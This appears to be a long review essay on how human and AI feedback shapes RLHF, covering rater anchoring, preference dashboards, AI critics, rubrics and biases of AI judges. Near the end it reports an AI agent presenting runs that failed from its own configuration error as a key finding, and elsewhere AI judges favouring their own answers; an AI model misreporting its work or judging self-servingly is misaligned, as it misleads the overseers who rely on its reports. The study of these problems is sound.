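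Written criticism would probably have been of little use to the first RLHF teams. The early studies established that people offer feedback richer than a comparison, but the 2009 email experiments also showed that using it could reduce accuracy. Scheurer's team later tested whether language models could follow a simple written instruction to remove certain words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version only 8.2%. The language models of 2019 were much smaller than the largest GPT-3. Today's models follow instructions far better, so written feedback may now be worth more than it was in these experiments.

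Wu's team collected and used error markings with T5 and a small text classifier, both published by 2020, so the method did not require better models. Marking errors took raters six minutes a question, no longer than the comparisons did.

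## Do raters judge better when they can see what the model has learned?

A rater who marks errors or writes comments gives the model more to learn from, but still doesn't find out what the model learned. The people who taught Thomaz and colleagues' simulated robot could at least watch it, and many stopped giving the kind of feedback that seemed to have no effect.

A learning system can show its teacher its current prediction, its uncertainty, an explanation of how it learns, or the changes caused by the teacher's input. Researchers had tried all of these before 2017, with mixed results. Amershi and colleagues concluded that some kinds of transparency help and others don't, and that designers need to test them with their intended users.

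### What helped the early teachers

Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, tested different kinds of information that a system can show people when requesting labels, including context, its prediction and its uncertainty. In one study, people labelled recordings of their own physical activity. In the other, they sorted strangers' emails into folders and judged whether strangers at work could be interrupted, and the researchers compared their answers with the strangers' own reports. According to Amershi and colleagues, people in both studies labelled most accurately when they saw enough context and the system's prediction, but not its uncertainty.

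A learner can also reveal its uncertainty through its questions. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had a robot called Simon use gestures to ask about demonstrations, so that its questions showed gaps in what it knew. Their pilot data suggested that this could make teaching more accurate and efficient, but that the teacher might find the interaction unbalanced.

The timing of the questions mattered. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) compared a robot that asked a question at every turn with one that asked only under certain conditions and one that waited for the teacher to invite questions. Amershi and colleagues report that the other two robots learned as fast as the first and that people preferred them. People who were questioned at every turn also understood less well how the robot learned, although each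 question told them something about it.

Explaining the learning process directly worked better. In *Tell me more?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave users of a music recommender a 15-minute tutorial on how it worked and how each kind of feedback would affect it. Participants quickly gained a sound understanding of how it made recommendations. Those whose understanding improved most were more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. People who were more interested in the recommender may have both learned more and tried harder, so this doesn't prove that understanding caused the better result.

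In an earlier experiment that Amershi and colleagues describe, Kulesza's team let people ask why a text classifier had put a message in one category rather than another. A bar graph showed how strongly the classifier associated a word with each category, and people could drag the bars to correct it. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but all of them had trouble because there were thousands of words to choose from and they could not see why changing one word affected apparently unrelated messages.

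People can see the effects of their own input most easily in a system that updates immediately. Amershi's team added a history of earlier models to CueFlik, a program for training image classifiers, and let people undo their changes. With these additions, people trained better models in the same time. One participant compared working without them to typing without a backspace key.

Seeing what a model has learned can change what people want from it as well as how they teach it. Music students used a system called Wekinator to build instruments controlled by gesture. The students learned to recognise bad training examples and record clearer ones, but some also changed their goals to suit what the system could do. This is harmless when a student is inventing an instrument, but a rater who lowered the standard for a chatbot in the same way would train it to keep its current behaviour.

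### What RLHF raters see

We know fairly well what raters saw in the main RLHF projects from published instructions and screenshots. Christiano's Atari contractors saw pairs of clips. In the InstructGPT screenshots from Ouyang's team, the rater reads a prompt and a response, scores the response's overall quality from 1 to 7, and ticks boxes for problems such as invented facts. On a second screen, the rater ranks all the responses to the prompt.

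| What a system can show | Early result | Main RLHF projects |
|---|---|---|
| Its prediction | Part of the most accurate display in Rosenthal and Dey's studies | Raters did not see the reward model's scores |
| Its uncertainty | Not part of that display | Christiano's team used it to select clips, but did not display it |
| How it learns | People who understood more were more satisfied | Instructions explained how to judge, and said little about training |
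| What the person's input changed | Better image classifiers in the same time | Bai's raters met a retrained model about once a week; others saw new outputs without an account of what had changed |

The blank in the last row has a practical explanation. Each CueFlik model learned from a single user, so any change in the model came from that user's input. An RLHF dataset can hold tens of thousands of comparisons, and a reward model trained without one of them would be almost identical. So an accurate display of what a rater's latest click had changed would usually show nothing.

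A company could still tell raters what their work is for. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2006 study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which users gave more ratings when the site told them how valuable their ratings were to other people. They gave even more when it described the value to people with similar tastes. The study measured how much people contributed, but not how well they judged.

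### How a prediction can spoil a label

The strongest reason for hiding the reward model's prediction from raters is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or answer that one has already seen. If raters adopt the prediction, the company pays for labels that only repeat what the model already predicted.

A simple calculation shows why the damage would be hard to notice. Suppose that one of two responses is really better, that a rater working alone identifies it with probability p, and that the model's prediction is right with probability a. If the company displays the prediction, the rater copies it in a share c of cases and otherwise judges as before. The chance of a correct label is then

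(1 − c) × p + c × a

The table uses p = 0.8, a = 0.9 and c = 0.5, and assumes that raters and the model make their mistakes independently.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 80% | 85% |
| Pairs on which two raters agree | 68% | 79% |
| Model's mistakes that a rater corrects | 80% | 40% |

The display replaces half of the raters' judgments with copies of the model's. This improves both of the usual measures. Labels become more accurate because the model is better than the rater, and raters agree more because they copy from the same source. But raters also correct only half as many of the model's mistakes. They wrongly contradict it half as often too, so a given disagreement is no more trustworthy than before.

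This explains how Rosenthal and Dey's result can be right and still be a poor guide for RLHF. Someone sorting a stranger's email is trying to find an answer the stranger knows, and a decent guess from the system helps. In RLHF, the company wants to measure the rater's own judgment. It could estimate c by showing raters a deliberately reversed prediction on a small share of pairs and counting how often they went along with it.

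*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* provides evidence that people follow a displayed number. Participants learned the rules and scoring of a delivery game on a grid, then chose between pairs of routes. The screen showed 39 of them the points collected along each route, and 43 of them each route's regret, or shortfall from the best possible play. Another 42 saw neither number. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but both groups that saw them shifted their choices significantly towards the routes those numbers favoured.

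The numbers in this experiment were correct and the researchers wanted participants to use them, so the experiment doesn't measure over-reliance. A reward model's scores, by contrast, contain the errors that raters are supposed to expose, and the experiment suggests that a company could not show raters these scores and expect them to ignore the information.

### A dashboard for choosing comparisons

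*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to Rosenthal and Dey. Its dashboard shows where the reward model is uncertain but hides its predicted rewards to avoid influencing the person's choice.

The dashboard arranges clips of a simulated robot in a circular chart, with similar behaviour grouped together. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, where the predictions of three copies of the reward model differ, and coloured lines mark those the user has already made. The user can pick any two groups of clips and say which is better. The software converts each answer into several pairwise preferences, so comparing a group of three clips with a group of five produces five preferences.

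The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence publicised this work in *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, which announced a 60% improvement to "a popular method for fine-tuning AI models". The figure comes from an experiment without a language model, in which ten people trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right.

All ten participants had worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year. Each spent 21 minutes giving feedback through the dashboard and another 21 through an ordinary interface that offered one pair at a time. The robots they trained with the dashboard earned an average reward of 1,043, 61% more than the 648 earned by the others. Seven of the ten sessions went better with the dashboard. If the two interfaces were equally good, a result of seven or more would occur by chance about 17% of the time, and Kompatscher and colleagues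 do not claim statistical significance. FCAI notes that the number of participants was limited.

A separate, statistically reliable figure of 69% comes from simulated users on six control tasks. But the simulated dashboard user chose which groups to compare by looking up their true rewards, which assumes that a person browsing the clips could tell how good they were. When the researchers limited every method to the same number of preferences, the dashboard's lead over ordinary comparisons shrank and was no longer significant.

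The evidence is stronger that the dashboard helped people work faster. Participants produced 87% more preferences with it in the same time, and 10.8% of these were wrong by the task's true reward, compared with 12.8% under the ordinary interface. They also found the dashboard harder to use, and even the participant who achieved the best result of all with it described the ordinary interface as less mentally demanding.

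The experiment can't show whether seeing the model's progress improves judgment. The software retrained the robot and produced new clips after every three minutes of feedback, so all the participants saw the effects of their feedback, whichever interface they used. The dashboard also changed several other things, including the choice of clips, the grouping and the record of past answers. Kompatscher and colleagues expect the dashboard to work best with fewer than 200 clips at a time, and doubt that it would scale to the range of things a language model can do.

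### Correcting the model's conclusions

A more direct way to involve raters is to tell them what the model has inferred from a choice and let them object. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student likes small classes, but nothing in a standard preference model rules out a preference for names that come early in the alphabet.

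Their method has a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense them into a few named dimensions. For films, the ten dimensions included emotional depth, humour and action. After each choice a person makes, the screen shows three provisional conclusions about their taste, such as that they love films with a lot of action. In one version, people could only keep or delete each conclusion, while in the other they could change it to any of five levels, from wanting to skip such films to loving them.

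The model then finds the weights θ, one for each dimension, that minimise

prediction error on the person's choices + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The middle term keeps the weights small. In the last term, θ̄ is the set of weights that the person's corrections imply, and μ determines how strongly those weights influence the result. When μ is zero, the model learns only from choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Everyone made 20 choices, and about two-thirds also saw and corrected the model's conclusions. The table compares models that used the corrections with models of the same people that did not. In the last column, zero means people liked the two models' summaries of their preferences equally, and a positive number means they preferred the summary from the model with corrections.

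| Task and kind of correction | Change in accuracy on other choices | Preference for its summary |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas, keep or delete | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or delete | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Corrections made the model more accurate in three of the four groups. The small loss in the third row could easily be chance, but those participants clearly preferred a summary that predicted their choices no better, so their approval was a poor test of the model's accuracy. This result is the closest these experiments come to measuring over-reliance, although it concerns people's trust in a description of themselves rather than their judgment of an answer.

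Anchoring may also have contributed to the accuracy gains. In the version with five levels, the software selected a level in advance, and someone who left it unchanged counted as agreeing. A person who has just confirmed a love of action films may also choose another action film partly to be consistent. Both models had to predict the same choices, but only one used what the person had confirmed.

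Most of the improvement did not depend on showing people anything. Restricting the model to the ten named dimensions made it 8.1 points more accurate on dilemmas and 6.8 on films than restricting it to ten random ones. The corrections helped most after only a few choices, and helped less as choices accumulated. On the dilemmas, they also worked best when μ was small. The researchers had set μ to 2 during the experiment, which gave people's stated views too much weight. Stumpf's email classifier had a similar problem in 2009, when the algorithm applied the students' suggestions too literally.

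### Help with finding mistakes

OpenAI's researchers have concentrated on helping raters assess the answer in front of them, rather than on showing them what the model has learned. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them.

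In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues did the same for code with a model called CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead reviewers. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they did not accept everything it wrote.

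Raters can resist a critique more easily than a score because a critique gives a reason they can check. That advantage shrinks when checking is difficult, as it was for the freelancers who judged answers about long stories. A persuasive critique could then mislead a rater, just as a persuasive answer can.

### Training raters to fit the formula

Researchers can also explain the algorithm's assumptions to raters and ask them to judge accordingly. In 2012, Knox and Stone wanted designers to do the opposite and fit the algorithm to the teacher. Both later helped write *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which argues that fitting the teacher to the algorithm is also worth trying.

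In one of its experiments, ten people learned to compare routes by the points collected and ten others by regret, with practice and feedback. Each group's choices matched the formula assumed for it significantly better than the choices of ten untrained people did. But reward functions learned from the people trained to count points led to comparatively poor play, which the researchers attribute to a weakness in the points formula.

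The training also had to carry over to a new task, because a company can't train raters on the examples it needs them to judge. When participants moved to a new game about a spaceship, those who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned to calculate regret judged no differently from untrained people and reported more difficulty concentrating.

The wording of the question also had some effect. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly but significantly towards counting points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no reliable difference in the same game. In a version with random events, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging instead led people to judge by regret significantly more often. These results show that wording can matter, but with nine or ten people in each group, they aren't enough for a designer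 to choose the wording.

The choice of formula matters little for chatbots, but the wording of the question might matter. The same raters may choose differently when asked which response is "better" than when asked which is "more helpful".

### Seeing what the votes add up to

Developers have begun to build the kind of overview that raters lack. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a set of comparisons into written principles that a person can inspect for bias. Movva, Milli and colleagues analysed seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) without deciding in advance what to look for.

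1. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns 32 features that describe how the two responses in a pair differ, of which about four apply to any one pair.
2. A language model reads examples and describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".
3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The features recovered about two-thirds of the predictive power of an ordinary reward model. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature that applied to the pair, compared with 33% for features that did not apply. The features correlate with people's choices and may not be the reasons for them, but a reward model can still learn from a correlation.

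The most worrying result is that refusing the user's request lowered a response's chance of winning in Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points, and voters often favoured toxic content over a refusal. In Bai's data, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who mixed the two datasets would be training on contradictory preferences. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the Arena data, the resulting reward model scored 37% higher on a standard safety test, with no loss of general performance.

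An Arena voter who rejects a refusal may just be annoyed at not getting an answer, and may not mean to teach a model to help everyone who makes the same request. Telling voters that their votes can have this effect might change how they vote. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites experiments in which people often changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes going against their own judgment to instil a norm.

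The value of showing raters what the model has learned depends on what the labels are for. A company that wants to know which answer a user likes should not show raters how their labels will change the model. But raters who consider those changes are better judges of how a model should behave towards the public. The Bradley-Terry formula represents both kinds of judgment as the same preference.

### The verdict on transparency

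The finding that people label better when they see a prediction did not carry over to RLHF practice, and raters' judgments are probably more useful as a result. Christiano's team did use the reward model's uncertainty to choose which clips to show, much as Simon's questions had been chosen, but the early studies give little reason to think that showing raters this uncertainty would have helped.

The clearest omission was showing raters the effect of their own input. By 2011, Kulesza's text classifier let people see and correct its reasoning, but the main RLHF pipelines offered raters nothing similar. In 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues presented people's inability to inspect or correct a preference model as a basic problem. This counts as a rediscovery because they mention none of the interactive experiments in their discussion of related work. Kompatscher and colleagues draw on research into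 visual labelling tools from 2018 onwards, but not on Isbell, Knox or Amershi.

The early pipelines may have lost little by not showing raters what the model had learned. Wojtowicz's corrections, where they helped, added between two and five points for models that learned one person's tastes from 20 choices. By the end, models that learned from choices alone were catching up. The pipelines' pooled reward models had far more choices to learn from. A company that builds a separate model for each user has fewer choices per model, so it has more to gain from asking users to check what the model has learned.

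## Do the lessons still matter when models do the rating?

Most of interactive machine learning's findings about teachers concern people who judge one output after another. AI developers have since moved part of this judging to other language models, answer-checking software, and written marking criteria.

The move began with constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described in a separate 2022 paper. They wrote a short list of principles about avoiding harm. A model criticised its own answers against a principle, rewrote them, and learned to imitate the rewritten versions. Then a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and the reward model learned about harm from those choices. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness. Judgments that a model makes in place of a human rater are generally called AI feedback.

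### Where rewards come from now

Some tasks need no judge. In mathematics and coding, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, software can check an answer against a known solution, and training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics. An AI judge scores a response on each criterion, and the scores add up to a reward.

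| Source of reward | What scores a response | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | A reward model fitted to raters' choices | Which response is better, pair by pair |
| AI feedback | A language model, or a reward model fitted to its choices | The principles |
| Automatic checks | Software | The tasks, the tests, and what to reward besides correctness |
| Rubrics | A language model applying the criteria | The criteria, unless a model writes those too |

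*RubricHub* (2026) describes human comparisons as the main signal in early work, followed by verifiable rewards and then rubrics. But there seem to be no public figures on how much of a leading model's training now relies on each.

Some methods that replace comparisons still depend on them. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for a prompt and another uses it to choose between two responses. Training rewards both models when the choice matches the one recorded in a dataset of pairwise preferences. Developers also use comparisons to test finished models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek compares its model's Chinese-language reports with those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and counts 350 wins, 162 losses and 15 ties.

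### A judge that doesn't tire

An AI judge can rate the same pair any number of times without getting bored. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models for *Reliability without Validity*. Sixteen of the models judged the same items repeatedly at the least random output setting. Their average self-agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for chatbot answers and 0.91 for harder questions with objectively correct answers. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite found that a judge's verdicts could match as little as 70% of the time at a more random setting, which is about as inconsistent as the people who judged their own ChatGPT answers twice, three days apart.

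A model can agree with itself and still judge badly. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, scored 0.992 for self-agreement, yet it picked the response in one position 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Larger models mostly did better. The preference for one position was under half a percentage point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but about 8 points for GPT-5.4. Swapping the two responses changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of the chatbot pairs and 17% of the harder ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs for three lighter models.

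The favoured position can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where the same model judged summaries, order affected its verdict in 329 cases, and in 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such cases, although its preference for one position in Norman's test was only 4 points. Engineers therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use that figure to correct its verdicts on every other task.

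More capable judges can still be swayed by the order of the options. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between a machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw, showing each pair in both orders. Models often chose correctly in only one order. In those cases, the more capable models' explanations of their correct choices identified the flaw more than 86% of the time, yet the same models picked the flawed design when the order was reversed.

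Asking twice, once in each order, prevents either response from gaining by its position, but it doesn't recover the lost information. If order settles a share c of pairs, and the judge picks response a with frequency s in the rest, then a's overall share is

(1 − c) × s + c × 0.5

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a median c of 0.40 across 27 sets of judgments by older models. At that c, an s of 0.8 would give a measured share of 0.68. Like a rater who clicks at random, a judge swayed by order shrinks the measured difference between two responses but doesn't create a preference where there was none. Order effects are therefore a fairly mild problem in training, as long as engineers swap or randomise the order of the responses.

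### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, since even a fair judge would show some correlation if longer answers were slightly better on average, and the way they measured it may partly explain the result. They warn against generalising beyond their one set of instructions. In a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, however, AI judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers were paired with unrelated questions.

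The evidence for self-preference is stronger, though researchers disagree about what causes it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

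This holds the answer fixed, so a model isn't counted as favouring itself just because it writes well. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. A small part of that gap arises because the other seven judges push a model's answer down when they move their own up. If all eight favour themselves equally, each raises its own answer by about 1.07 places, and the others' favouritism accounts for the remaining 0.15. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

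Żatuchin looked for the same thing in data that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, and didn't find it. Five models had each chosen between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films, and all five favored the model-written ones. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. But a model picked its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the other results, which could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an extra preference of 5 points.

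The two results may be compatible. A product description restates given facts, while a medical answer contains the model's opinions. A judge that favours a certain treatment will recommend it in its own answer and mark down answers that don't, even if it doesn't recognise its own prose. Żatuchin makes a similar point about an experiment in which models judged passages they had written from their own knowledge.

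Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared pool. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selection. When the researchers attached labels, the judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the others, whatever the true source. With Ansari's judges, however, revealing the models' names slightly weakened the bias. On this evidence, hiding names is an easy precaution but can't be relied on to remove bias.

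The remedy depends on whether a judge favours its own answers or model-written text in general. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families, which should dilute any one model's preference for its own answers. But if all the judges favour model-written text, the panel will too, and only a comparison with human ratings would reveal the bias.

### Do AI judges inherit human biases?

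Singhal and colleagues found that reward models can learn shortcuts, such as favoring longer answers. No equally direct test seems to exist for a general-purpose language model acting as a judge.

Rubrics learned from comparisons could pass on the same tastes while making them sound more respectable. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs in which the shorter response is more accurate, and they choose the longer one in 60. A rubric that favors thoroughness, and so leads the judge to the longer response, matches 60 of their choices, while one that favors accuracy matches 40. A system rewarded for matching the choices will learn to write the first rubric, and a reader would find nothing odd about it.

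But AI judges don't simply copy people. The people in Laurito's experiment mostly rejected the GPT-4 descriptions that every model preferred, so the models probably didn't get that preference from people. A developer who removed every human bias from the comparisons would still have to look for biases that only models have.

### Where people still judge

People write many of the criteria, but models are starting to write them too. *Writer-R1* (2026) trained a small model on 19,000 rubrics from a larger one. When other models used the small model's criteria to revise their writing, the revisions scored about as well as, or slightly better than, those guided by human-curated criteria.

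Experts also review finished work. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) describes an OpenAI test in which experts used detailed rubrics to compare AI and human work on about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports tests of models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, gives an example of an error that an expert reviewer can catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small an output limit, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which a judge with the same misunderstanding would have no reason to question.

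The earlier findings don't all apply equally to these experts. They make fewer judgments than raters did, so fatigue should matter less, but one expert's taste can now affect every response that a criterion covers. Writing criteria also resembles what Stumpf's students did when they suggested words for sorting emails, and those students tended to name features the software had already learned. Experts also adjust to the model's progress. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, even though the standard for a good chart hadn't changed.

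Companies need people to check the AI judges, too, and the usual check can flatter them. Norman's judges matched human experts on 79% to 85% of chatbot comparisons, but scored only 0.38 to 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. But at that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably explain much of the rest of the gap, because the percentages leave out every pair the experts called a tie. Those are the close cases, where a judge that always names a winner is most likely to do so without a real basis.

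Chatbot users who press thumbs-up are volunteers who want something from the system and notice when it changes, so they are closer to Cobot's trainers than to hired annotators. Missing feedback becomes a problem again, since Cobot's most devoted trainers gave less feedback over time. The table uses invented figures to show how this could mislead a company that trains on the share of positive ratings.

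| | Familiar style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that please the user | 90% | 80% |
| Pleased users who press thumbs-up | 0.5% | 2% |
| Displeased users who press thumbs-down | 5% | 5% |
| Ratings per 100,000 replies | 450 up, 500 down | 1,600 up, 1,000 down |
| Positive share of ratings | 47% | 62% |

The new style pleases fewer people but gets the better score because its novelty makes pleased users more likely to respond. Heavy users can also dominate the data again, and users' generosity no longer cancels out if it varies between kinds of reply. The GPT-4o rollback showed that companies do train on such ratings and can be misled by them. Unlike Cobot, which adapted to the person who trained it, a chatbot is trained on everyone's clicks together, so users see the system change without learning what their own feedback did.

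### Obsolete, or concentrated in fewer hands?

The case that AI feedback makes the lessons obsolete is strong where software can check the answer. A proof checker's verdict doesn't vary with mood or with the order in which answers are shown. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training also tolerates many erroneous rewards. Someone still has to choose the tests, though, and Wen's programming experiment, which rewarded a model for passing only the two simplest tests, suggests that this choice can matter a lot.

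For open-ended work the case is weaker. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a research assistant with evolving rubrics, argues that concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's bias. That is plausible, but Ansari's judges favoured themselves with or without a rubric. The rubric's criteria were broad, such as how useful an answer was, but Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues in which judges still favoured themselves when the criteria were yes-or-no.

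Relying on one judge also limits how much information the labels provide, however many there are. If one model makes a thousand judgments and its errors have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for raters who share working conditions makes them equivalent to about ten independent judgments. A million would still be equivalent to only about ten. These figures are illustrative, but there is a limit for any judge whose errors are positively correlated.

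So the second reading, that AI feedback moves the old problems to fewer and more influential human judgments, fits open-ended work better. But some of the influence has also passed to the judge model, whose preferences nobody chose. The findings about tired or bored raters matter less than they did in 2020, but those about shared bias matter more, because a judge model's preference can affect every label in the dataset, while a hired rater's odd preference affected only that person's labels.
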